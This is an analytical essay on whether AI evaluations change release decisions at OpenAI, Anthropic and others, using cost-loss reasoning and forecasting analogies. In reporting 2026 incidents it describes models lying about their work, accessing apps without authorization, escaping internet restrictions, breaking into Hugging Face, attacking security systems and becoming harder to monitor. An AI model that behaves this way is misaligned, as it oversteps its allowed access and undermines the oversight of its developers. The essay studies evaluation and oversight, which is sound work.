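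In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. A *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* said the company had intended to launch it in October, which suggests that this decision changed an existing plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. News reports disagreed about whether the decision was final. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release the model.

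GPT-6.1 is the closest example of test results stopping a release. The tests measured whether the model stayed within its instructions and reported honestly on what it had done, so they were not dangerous capability evaluations in the usual sense. OpenAI had also paused its most advanced training already, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up less by withholding its successor than it would have by withholding a first flagship. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted a way to determine how the company had reached it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported it, but noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

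### Strong results and ordinary releases

Claude Opus 4.6 had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge in Anthropic's evaluations, and by February 2026 the model was on general sale under ASL-3. Anthropic judged that it could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel weapons. It rated that risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty", and in the summary of its risk report the only current measure against it is continued monitoring of capabilities. The same summary justifies the company's continued development and deployment in one sentence, on the grounds that staying in business lets Anthropic do other beneficial things. A reader cannot tell from this how much worse the results would have had to be for Anthropic to restrict the model. (Whether such reports are good enough is a separate matter.)

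Besides its worrying cybersecurity scores, GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI called the decline serious and made it a research priority, but still released the model two days after clearing it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI defended the release by saying that Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. The company also added monitoring of that reasoning to the released product, a sensible precaution that depends on the monitorability that had declined.

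Some releases have no public dangerous capability results to act on. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its paper reported scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge but no dangerous capability evaluation. DeepSeek also let anyone download the weights. Anthropic can tighten the safeguards on Opus 4.6 if a later test goes badly, but DeepSeek cannot recall copies of R1 from other people's computers. An evaluation of a model released this way can influence the release only if it happens before launch.

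### Why incidents moved decisions faster

On September 20, 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. An AI agent in a training run had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted until October 1. OpenAI had never stopped so much work at once because of an evaluation score. It then trained its frontier models without live internet access and set up a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

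OpenAI responded to the July break-in at Hugging Face by immediately stopping its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

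OpenAI cited both the break-in and the Astra evaluation as reasons for slowing down, but its account shows that some of their effects differed. OpenAI paused work for two weeks after the break-in. After the August 7 evaluation result, it mostly changed the conditions under which work could continue, by extending its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It had previously required this monitoring only for training and evaluations.

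One reason for the difference is that an incident is harder to dispute than a test result. Evaluators have to defend the link between a proxy task and real harm, but once a model has broken into another company, its ability to do so is clear. Incidents are also more urgent, because the same thing could happen again that night if executives do nothing. When a model gets a high score before launch, executives usually have several weeks to add safeguards and can still go ahead with the launch.

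Incidents also have witnesses, whereas a company can keep a test score private until it chooses to publish it. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI's executives could expect blame if it happened again, much as the Australian water managers expected blame for ignoring a known drought risk. OpenAI's employees were watching too, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of its researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

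Incidents do not always stop work. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them internet access. Anthropic said in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk that month because of the incidents. Yet the company thought its original arguments probably still supported the old rating, and senior staff disagreed about the change. The incidents made them less sure of their reasoning but did not refute any particular step in it.

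OpenAI may also have been unusually ready to stop in September. Nine days before the pause began, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with staff and hoped rival companies would join. Demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage might have made a pause in training easier to accept, although there is no direct evidence that it influenced the decision.

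Incidents can also lead to better evaluations. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models its hardest hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI used this result in its case for releasing Astra. Earlier in 2026, during internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, OpenAI had seen unwanted behavior that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what staff had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

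### The cases compared

| Date | Model | Result or incident | What the company did | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | No published dangerous capability result | Released the weights to everyone | Not applicable |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Passed a cybersecurity alert threshold | Released it, tested more often and sped up work on safeguards | Google was already developing safeguards |
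| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Need for stronger safeguards not ruled out | Released it under ASL-3 | Anthropic had prepared ASL-3 in advance |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence of High capability in biology | Released it with safeguards for High | OpenAI had announced its plans in June |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | High biology and chemistry knowledge | Kept it on general sale under ASL-3 | No visible change to explain |
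| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Found and exploited unknown software flaws | Limited it to partners | Publicity and ties with large customers |
| July–Aug 2026 | OpenAI's latest models | Break-in at Hugging Face | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Concern about Astra's capabilities |
| Aug–Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Reached Critical in cybersecurity | Delayed it, added safeguards and limited some abilities | Recent escapes and staff departures |
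| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Became harder to monitor | Released it with extra monitoring | The monitoring also addressed the earlier break-in |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Paused training and evaluation for 11 days | Talk of a pause and a shortage of computing power |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Fell short in tests of behavior | Held it back | The training pause and political attention |

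Test results led companies to add safeguards or narrow access much more often than to stop a release. None of the dangerous capability results in the table led a company to abandon a model. Even Astra, at the highest level in OpenAI's framework, reached customers about a month after the first warning. OpenAI held back only one model altogether, after it failed tests of its behavior.

The table probably makes evaluations look more influential than they are, because companies have much more reason to announce that a test made them more careful than to announce that executives read a worrying result and carried on. Most of the cases also come from two American companies, with one each from Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, so the pattern may not hold across the industry.

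Still, test results did change some of these companies' release decisions. Safeguards let executives respond to a warning without giving up the launch, and executives were most willing to use safeguards that were ready before the result arrived, as with Opus 4. An evaluation is therefore much more likely to change the terms of a release than to prevent it.

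## Working out which decision a result could change

Anyone who commissions a dangerous capability evaluation should first write down who will decide, by what date, between which options, and what they would do without the test. People tend to skip the last item, but it determines whether a result can change the decision. If a company would add strict biological filters anyway, a result showing dangerous capability only confirms the plan. The test can change the decision only if a result showing no such capability would persuade the company to leave the filters out.

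An entry might say that on May 1 the chief executive will choose between last year's biological filters and stricter ones, and would choose the stricter ones if no test were run. The commissioner can then ask the chief executive which test result would lead them to choose last year's filters instead. If no result would, the money would be better spent on a different test or on the filters.

A dated entry would also give outsiders a record of earlier plans, which was missing in most of the Anthropic and OpenAI cases. Outsiders can currently see little effect from third-party testing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* counted 179 significant findings by outside evaluators and found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response to 154 of them.

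Naming the decision changes what evaluators test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through a case in which someone must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The evaluators first ask whether the test will be the only basis for the decision, and whether experts will interpret the results or the score will determine the verdict automatically. They also learn that the decision-maker cares only about the next year and one jurisdiction, so they can ignore attacks on nuclear plants if that jurisdiction has none.

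If the decision-maker is worried only about people who already work at these facilities, the evaluators can also drop the skill of researching the target from outside, because insiders don't need help with it. They would then test whether the model can help someone move from one computer to another inside the network undetected by standard security software. A general hacking test could have produced a high score on skills that don't matter here. Gekker and colleagues base this advice on their experience as evaluators and say it still needs to be validated by experiments.

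Evaluators also need to know which product the company is deciding about, since a model that can run code and browse the web may be more dangerous than the same model without those tools. Charnock and colleagues suggest that even a company that puts information security first could share the model's standing instructions, permissions and tools.

### The decisions available

Launch is only one of the decisions that a result could change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two steps that follow when a model crosses a threshold in a safety framework. The developer adds safeguards, then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment. Other decisions come before and after these:

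| Decision | Who makes it | The result must arrive before | Likely choice without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to continue training | Company executives | The next stage of training | Continue |
| Whether staff may use the model | Company executives | The first internal use | Allow it |
| Which safeguards to build | Company executives and safety staff | Engineers start work, possibly months before launch | Reuse the last model's safeguards |
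| Who gets access | Company executives | The company promises access to customers | All customers |
| When to release the model | Company executives | The company commits to a date | Release on schedule |
| Whether to publish the weights | Company executives | Publication | Varies by company |
| Whether to change safeguards after launch | Company executives | The next scheduled risk review | Keep them |
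| Whether to require safeguards or restrict the model | Regulators, where the law allows it | Any legal deadline for acting | Do nothing |

The last column is a guess at common practice, and a commissioner should replace it with the actual plan. The people in the second column also rely on others. For example, OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results for o3 and o4-mini and determined that neither model reached the High threshold in any category. An evaluator whose result goes to such a group has to help it judge the model's capability, while the executive who sets the launch date may mostly need to know how long a new safeguard would take.

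### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a rule for deciding whether to act on a forecast. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Suppose a safeguard costs C, whether or not it is needed, and prevents a loss of L if the harm would otherwise occur. If the probability of harm is p, the expected loss without the safeguard is p × L. The safeguard is worth adding when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

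The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which a given decision-maker would choose a different action. It is separate from the capability thresholds in safety frameworks. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) explains that the ratio depends on the user and what they want the forecast for.

A test has decision value only if at least one of its possible results would move the probability across the decision threshold. In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, meaning that it will cause a loss of 20 units unless the company adds a safeguard. The safeguard costs 1 unit, so the decision threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Without a test, the company should add the safeguard, because 10% is above 5%.

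Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 70% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would flag 80 of the dangerous models and 270 of the safe ones, so the probability of danger after a flag is 80/350, or 22.9%. It would clear 20 dangerous models and 630 safe ones, so the probability after a clear result is 20/650, or 3.1%. Since 3.1% is below 5%, the company should leave the safeguard out after a clear result.

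Adding the safeguard to all 1,000 models would cost 1,000 units. If the company uses the test, it pays 350 units for safeguards on the flagged models and loses 400 units to the 20 dangerous models that the test misses. The total is 750, which makes the test worth 250 units, or 0.25 per model. A perfect test would be worth 0.9 per model, since the company would pay only for safeguards on the 100 dangerous models.

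A slightly worse test may not change the decision at all. If it flags only 60% of dangerous models, it clears 40 of the 100 dangerous models along with the 630 safe ones, so a cleared model still has a 6.0% chance of being dangerous. That risk is high enough that the company should add the safeguard whatever the result. With these numbers, the test can change the decision only if it flags at least about 67% of dangerous models.

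The better test also becomes worthless if the company is deciding whether to withhold the model and withholding it would mean a loss of 10 units. The decision threshold is then 10/20, or 50%. A flag raises the probability that the model is dangerous to only 22.9%, so the company should release the model whatever the result. A test that caught 80 of the 100 dangerous models could change this decision only if it flagged fewer than 80 of the 900 safe ones, which means clearing more than 91% of safe models instead of 70%.

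In the first version of the example, all of the test's value comes from letting the company skip a safeguard it would otherwise have added. Expected harm rises from zero to 0.4 units per model, while the company saves 0.65 units on safeguards. Some people who commission evaluations to make AI safer would be unhappy with that exchange. They would do more for safety by testing models that the company would otherwise release without the safeguard.

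### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that the safeguard works perfectly, that the company counts the whole loss and that it cares only about average costs. It also assumes that the test is free, its result is a simple yes or no, and there are only two options. The table uses the better test throughout and changes one number at a time:

| Change to the example | Decision threshold | Probability after a flag | Probability after a clear result | Choice without a test | Value of the test |
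|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 22.9% | 3.1% | Add the safeguard | 0.25 |
| Initial probability of danger is 4% | 5% | 10.0% | 1.2% | Leave it out | 0.32 |
| Safeguard averts only half the loss | 10% | 22.9% | 3.1% | Either | 0.45 |
| Loss is 200 | 0.5% | 22.9% | 3.1% | Add the safeguard | 0 |
| Company counts only a tenth of the loss | 50% | 22.9% | 3.1% | Leave it out | 0 |

When the initial probability is 4%, the company would have left the safeguard out, but it adds one if the test raises a flag. The test then reduces expected harm from 0.8 units to 0.16.

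A leaky safeguard makes the test more valuable because it leaves the company exactly undecided, and new information is most useful to someone who is undecided. Similarly, the relative value of weather forecasts is highest for users whose ratio of cost to loss equals the usual frequency of the event. Even the weaker test, which flagged 60% of dangerous models, would be worth 0.27 units here.

When the loss L is very large, a test has to flag almost all dangerous models before it can justify removing a safeguard. If L is 200, it would need to flag about 97% of them. This is an argument for precautionary safeguards like those on Claude Opus 4. A decision-maker who is especially averse to catastrophe would effectively use a larger L and reach the same conclusion.

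The company may also count only part of the loss, because it pays for the safeguard while other people suffer most of the harm. If it counts 2 units out of 20, its decision threshold is 50% and the test can't change its decision. A regulator who counts all 20 would still have a threshold of 5%, so the same report could change the regulator's decision. An evaluator who knows only the size of the harm cannot tell whether a company will act.

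In the original example, the company should pay at most 0.25 units for the test, including the cost of any delay to the launch.

If the test produces a score, evaluators can move the pass mark. Suppose a stricter mark makes the weaker test flag 80% of dangerous models but clear only 50% of safe ones. The probability that a cleared model is dangerous falls from 6.0% to 4.3%, which is below the threshold, and the test, previously useless, is now worth 0.07 units. The gain is small, but it requires no change to the test's questions.

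A decision with more than two options has more than one threshold. Suppose harm would mean a loss of 20 units, and a company can do nothing, add a safeguard that averts half the loss for 1 unit, or withhold the model for 10 units. It should add the safeguard once the probability of harm passes 10%, but withhold the model only when the probability passes 90%, because the risk that remains after the safeguard has to justify withholding. This is one explanation for why Anthropic and OpenAI responded to most of the worrying results with safeguards.

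All these calculations treat the probabilities as known, but in practice they are rough estimates, and the miss rate is especially hard to establish. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a test as an estimate of the lower bound of what AI systems can do. If elicitation is weak, evaluators could miss far more than 20% of dangerous models.

A commissioner without precise numbers can still use the rule by asking how wide a range of decision-makers a test could help. The better test has value for anyone whose threshold lies between 3.1% and 22.9%. Weather researchers publish similar ranges. For forecasts of unusually warm temperatures one day ahead, *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) found that a single forecast had value for thresholds from 6% to 56%. An ensemble, which combines many forecasts to estimate probabilities, had value from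 1% to 71%. The ensemble could therefore help people who would act on a risk as low as 1%, for whom the single forecast had no value.

### Results that arrive too late

Acting on a result usually gets more expensive as a launch approaches. Early in development, a company may be able to add a safeguard without moving the launch date. Once it has promised the model to customers, the same safeguard could delay the launch, and its cost might rise from 1 unit to 10, which would raise the decision threshold from 5% to 50%. A flag that would have justified the safeguard early in development might no longer justify it, even though the model is just as dangerous.

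Outside evaluators have often had only days to test a model. In April 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester said this was a time for more caution.

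The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published testing times, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checking only some of the entries. These are some of the clearest:

| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
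| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. None of the testing periods in the table was that long. METR did get access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, but it shared its preliminary results only six days before the release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it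 needed would have taken too long to develop.

Companies publish testing times for only some models, so the list may not be representative. It also leaves out the companies' own tests, which can start earlier and have more influence on a launch. Even a short test can change the launch date if the result is alarming enough, as probably happened with GPT-6 Astra. But an evaluator who reports six days before a launch is unlikely to get a company to build a safeguard that takes two months.

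Some reviews come out long after a model's launch. METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May, three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because the review came out 16 weeks after July 15, the finding had lost much of its value as an early warning, although Anthropic can still use it when judging its next models.

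Companies have started to give some evaluators earlier access. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, which Anthropic hopes will close the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-deployment evaluations, according to carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026).

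Early access matters most for decisions that come before the launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. By the time evaluators see the final version, staff may have been using the model for weeks. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the order of events at Hugging Face supports the argument.

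A fixed waiting period would guarantee some time for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor and then wait at least 10 days before using the model internally for anything except safety testing. The minimum could later rise to 90 days. Ten calendar days is much less than the 20 business days in the European code, so the initial wait would mainly help evaluators whose tests were ready to run.

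Evaluators who cannot get involved earlier can try to inform a later decision. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether the model fitted the existing trend in capabilities, then extended that trend to assess whether anything OpenAI might build in the next six months could be dangerous. A company can still use this kind of assessment after the launch, when deciding which safeguards to prepare for the next model.

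Predicting further ahead makes the answer less accurate. For the users they helped most, the ensemble's temperature forecasts in the 2026 weather study achieved about 70% of the value of a perfect forecast one day ahead and about 27% ten days ahead. An early evaluation could still be the better choice if it arrives while safeguards are cheap.

### Farmers who acted on a forecast

*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which farmers in Telangana, India, changed expensive plans because of a forecast. These farmers have to decide how much to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. An early monsoon means a longer growing season and better harvests. Some farmers expected the rains up to four weeks earlier than others.

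The researchers randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. They offered farmers in 100 villages (497 households) a forecast of when the monsoon would start, farmers in 50 villages (248 households) insurance against a late monsoon, and farmers in the other 100 villages (495 households) neither, according to *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials. More than 85% of the households offered the forecast took it.

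Farmers got the forecast in May 2022, about 40 days before the rains. They learned that it would have been right to within a week in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten. An agricultural institute that farmers in the area already trusted helped deliver it. Before giving anyone the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans across a calendar to show when they thought the monsoon would come. The researchers repeated the exercise about two weeks after the first visit.

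The forecast was for an average monsoon, and it proved correct. Farmers in the forecast villages ended up with expectations 26% closer to the true date than farmers in the villages that got neither offer (p = 0.031). Insurance had no such effect. What farmers then did depended on what they had believed before:

| What the farmer had expected | What the forecast meant | Change in land planted |
|---|---|---|
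| An early monsoon | Worse news than expected | Down 22% (p = 0.003) |
| An average monsoon | No news | No significant change |
| A late monsoon | Better news than expected | Up 21% (p = 0.061) |

Each comparison is with farmers who had similar expectations but did not get the forecast. Farmers who got the forecast and had expected a late monsoon also spent 31% more on seed, labor and other inputs, and were 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop. If Burlig and colleagues had looked only at average investment, they would have found almost no effect, because the increases and decreases canceled out. Someone who counts how often AI evaluations change decisions could make the same mistake by treating every unchanged plan as a failure, when some results may have confirmed what the executives already thought.

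The benefits to farmers were smaller and less certain than the changes in planting. Floods hit many of the villages in July, and farmers who had planted more did not earn clearly higher profits. Food consumption per person rose by 7% across the forecast group, and an overall welfare index rose slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.048). The researchers had planned to split farmers into two groups by their expectations but changed to three because about 40% already expected the monsoon within the forecast dates. Other groupings gave similar results.

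This is good evidence that people respond to information according to how much it differs from what they expected. It is weaker evidence about timing, because no group received the same forecast later. The national weather service's forecast came only two weeks before the monsoon and covered a different region, so comparing the two forecasts cannot isolate the effect of early delivery. The farmers also had advantages that AI executives lack. They knew the forecast's record, controlled their own land and would benefit personally from using the information well.

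Evaluators could easily copy the exercise with the beans. Before releasing any results, they could ask each decision-maker how likely the model is to be dangerous and what they plan to do about it, and record the answers. If the evaluation then flagged the model as dangerous, an executive who had said 2% would have good reason to reconsider, whereas one who had said 60% should already have ordered the safeguard.

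## Designing the evaluation with decision-makers or delivering it to them

Executives play a small part in an evaluation when they give their estimates before the test, as the farmers in Telangana did for researchers, but they could play a much bigger one. In a co-designed evaluation, evaluators and decision-makers together choose the question, the thresholds, the form of the report and the date. In a delivered evaluation, experts choose these alone and hand over the result when they finish.

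| Choice | Co-designed evaluation | Delivered evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Both sides start from a decision and agree on what would inform it. | Evaluators pick a danger they consider important. |
| Threshold | Both sides agree before the test which results would call for which action. | Evaluators choose a pass mark, or leave readers to choose one. |
| Form of report | Decision-makers comment on a blank mock-up. | Evaluators use their usual format. |
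| Date | Both sides work back from the date of the decision. | The report comes out when it is ready. |

Many evaluations are partly designed with decision-makers and partly delivered to them, for instance when a company sets the date and leaves everything else to the evaluators. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models and let them apply their own methods, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

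An evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 in June was also mostly delivered to decision-makers rather than designed with them. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, the interface that outside programs use to access a model. Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. Based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. An executive would have learned little from this about how close the model was to a threshold.

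### The loading dock

*Countering the Loading-Dock Approach to Linking Science and Decision Making* (Cash, Borck and Patt, 2006) criticizes scientists who deliver information the way a manufacturer might leave goods on a loading dock, hoping somebody will collect them.

Their paper examines how the Pacific islands and southern Africa, the two regions in the earlier comparison, organized their El Niño forecasting. In 1997 forecasters from southern Africa's weather services began to meet before each rainy season to agree on the chances of below-normal, near-normal and above-normal rainfall over large areas. They then passed the forecast on to governments, the media and farmers. Many farmers would rather have known when the rains would start and whether a dry spell would interrupt them, but they could say so only after the forecast was finished.

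By contrast, as the 1997 El Niño developed, the Pacific center's staff explained to island governments what a drought would do to local water supplies. Several governments set up task forces that repaired water systems and urged people to save water.

Cash, Borck and Patt conclude that someone has to do four jobs that forecasters tend to neglect. The Pacific center did all four. Convening means getting the right people into the same room. Translation means making sure they understand one another, since "normal rainfall" may mean different things to a forecaster and a farmer. Collaboration means producing the information together, and mediation means settling disputes when the participants want different things.

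The center also had an easier job than the forecasters in southern Africa. The islands had small governments, so a few visits could reach most of the decision-makers, and El Niño probably affects their rainfall more predictably. Still, the criticism applies well to system cards. A company publishes dozens of test results for all readers at once, and a regulator has to work out which ones are relevant to a decision.

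### Evidence that joint work helps, and a warning

A rule change at an American research program offers a somewhat better test. The National Estuarine Research Reserve System, a network of protected coastal sites, funds research meant to help people manage coasts. Its grants once let scientists work alone but later required them to collaborate with the intended users. *Co-producing Science for Sustainability* (Arnott, Neuenfeldt and Lemos, 2020) compared roughly 120 projects from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s. Projects under the later rules involved users more closely, and their findings were used more.

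This is more persuasive than a set of success stories because the funder changed the rules for everyone, including scientists who would not have sought out users. But it still compares earlier projects with later ones, and other things changed over those years. People who spent months on a project also have a reason to report that it was useful. On the other hand, the later projects had less time to find users, which should have made the difference look smaller.

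Decision-makers can also fail to adopt a good result from a trial they helped design. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities had run with a team of behavioral scientists. Most tested changes to the wording or design of messages to residents, such as bill reminders. The cities had helped design the trials and received the results, but they adopted a tested version in only 27% of cases.

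Some of the new versions had not worked, so nobody should have expected cities to adopt all of them. But the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones they adopted. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent. Cities adopted 67% of those changes, compared with 12% of new messages.

DellaVigna and colleagues mostly blame inertia. An improved version of the standard letter goes out again the next year unless somebody changes it back, whereas a new letter goes out again only if somebody finds the staff and money to send it. The cities did not choose at random which trials would use existing letters, so other differences may explain part of this very large gap.

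This is another reason for AI evaluators to put results into procedures that a company already has, such as a release review, where somebody has to deal with a finding on a known date. Co-design probably won't be enough to get a finding acted on if it needs a new committee to consider it.

### What joint work costs

*The Dark Side of Coproduction* (Oliver, Kothari and Mays, 2019) argues that enthusiasm for joint research exceeds the evidence for its benefits. It describes drawbacks that supporters often leave out, including the time and money required, conflict between participants and damage to researchers' reputation for independence. It recommends that researchers decide case by case whether joint work is worthwhile.

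AI has few decision-makers, which keeps some of these costs down, but it also has few people who can evaluate a frontier model well. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people from Apollo to spend four months inside OpenAI, which is two person-years of skilled work on one company. Companies may make the shortage worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once, to prevent them from carrying secrets from one to the other.

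Designing an evaluation together doesn't give the participants equal influence. *The Politics of Co-production* (Turnhout, Metze and colleagues, 2020) argues that joint projects often reproduce existing inequalities, because participants with more money and authority get to frame the problem. An AI company controls the model, the computers and most of the information, and it can usually decide who takes part. The people who would suffer from a biological attack are not included.

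Another risk is capture, in which evaluators start to serve the interests of the organization they are meant to check. Even without a bribe, an evaluator might drop an awkward question because asking it could jeopardize next year's access, or because they have come to like the staff. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end its access at any time.

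These are good reasons to doubt that METR could restrain a determined company, but they don't show that its findings are biased. METR has bluntly disagreed with Anthropic in some of its published work, most clearly in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report.

### A review from outside

METR reviewed a section in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were not detailed enough, and their framing could have influenced the answers. METR's research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

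METR objected to the argument as well as the data. Anthropic had looked for complete automation of research, but AI could become dangerous earlier by making human researchers much faster.

METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. Evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out persuaded METR that the risk was very low, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public claim that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic's executives could not have known in February that no such claim would appear by May. They seem to have made a sound judgment on weak evidence, and the same reasoning could support a bad judgment next time.

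A reader in a hurry could easily miss the review's criticism of the evidence. A company could accurately summarize the review in a presentation as "METR agrees that the risk is very low," but the criticism is far more useful to anyone deciding about the next model.

METR had a fair amount of access for an outside reviewer. Anthropic gave it non-public material, and it could also draw on its earlier review of the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. For that earlier review, METR had received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR could publish its disagreement, and it made no specific redactions to the updated review at Anthropic's request.

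The review came too late to affect the launch, and METR could hope to change only the report's text and the next survey. It recommended a larger sample, more detailed answer options, different framing and additional indicators that might give earlier warning. All of these changes would have been easier to make before Anthropic ran the survey. But if METR had helped design the survey, someone else would have had to review it.

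### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, usually on its premises and with its equipment, but is employed by an outside organization. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give such evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise.

Anthropic began hosting outside evaluators in October, with six people from METR. It gave them almost the same internal tools as its own risk assessment team and compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the bank. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic's policy does say that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that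 Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, although it can require redactions.

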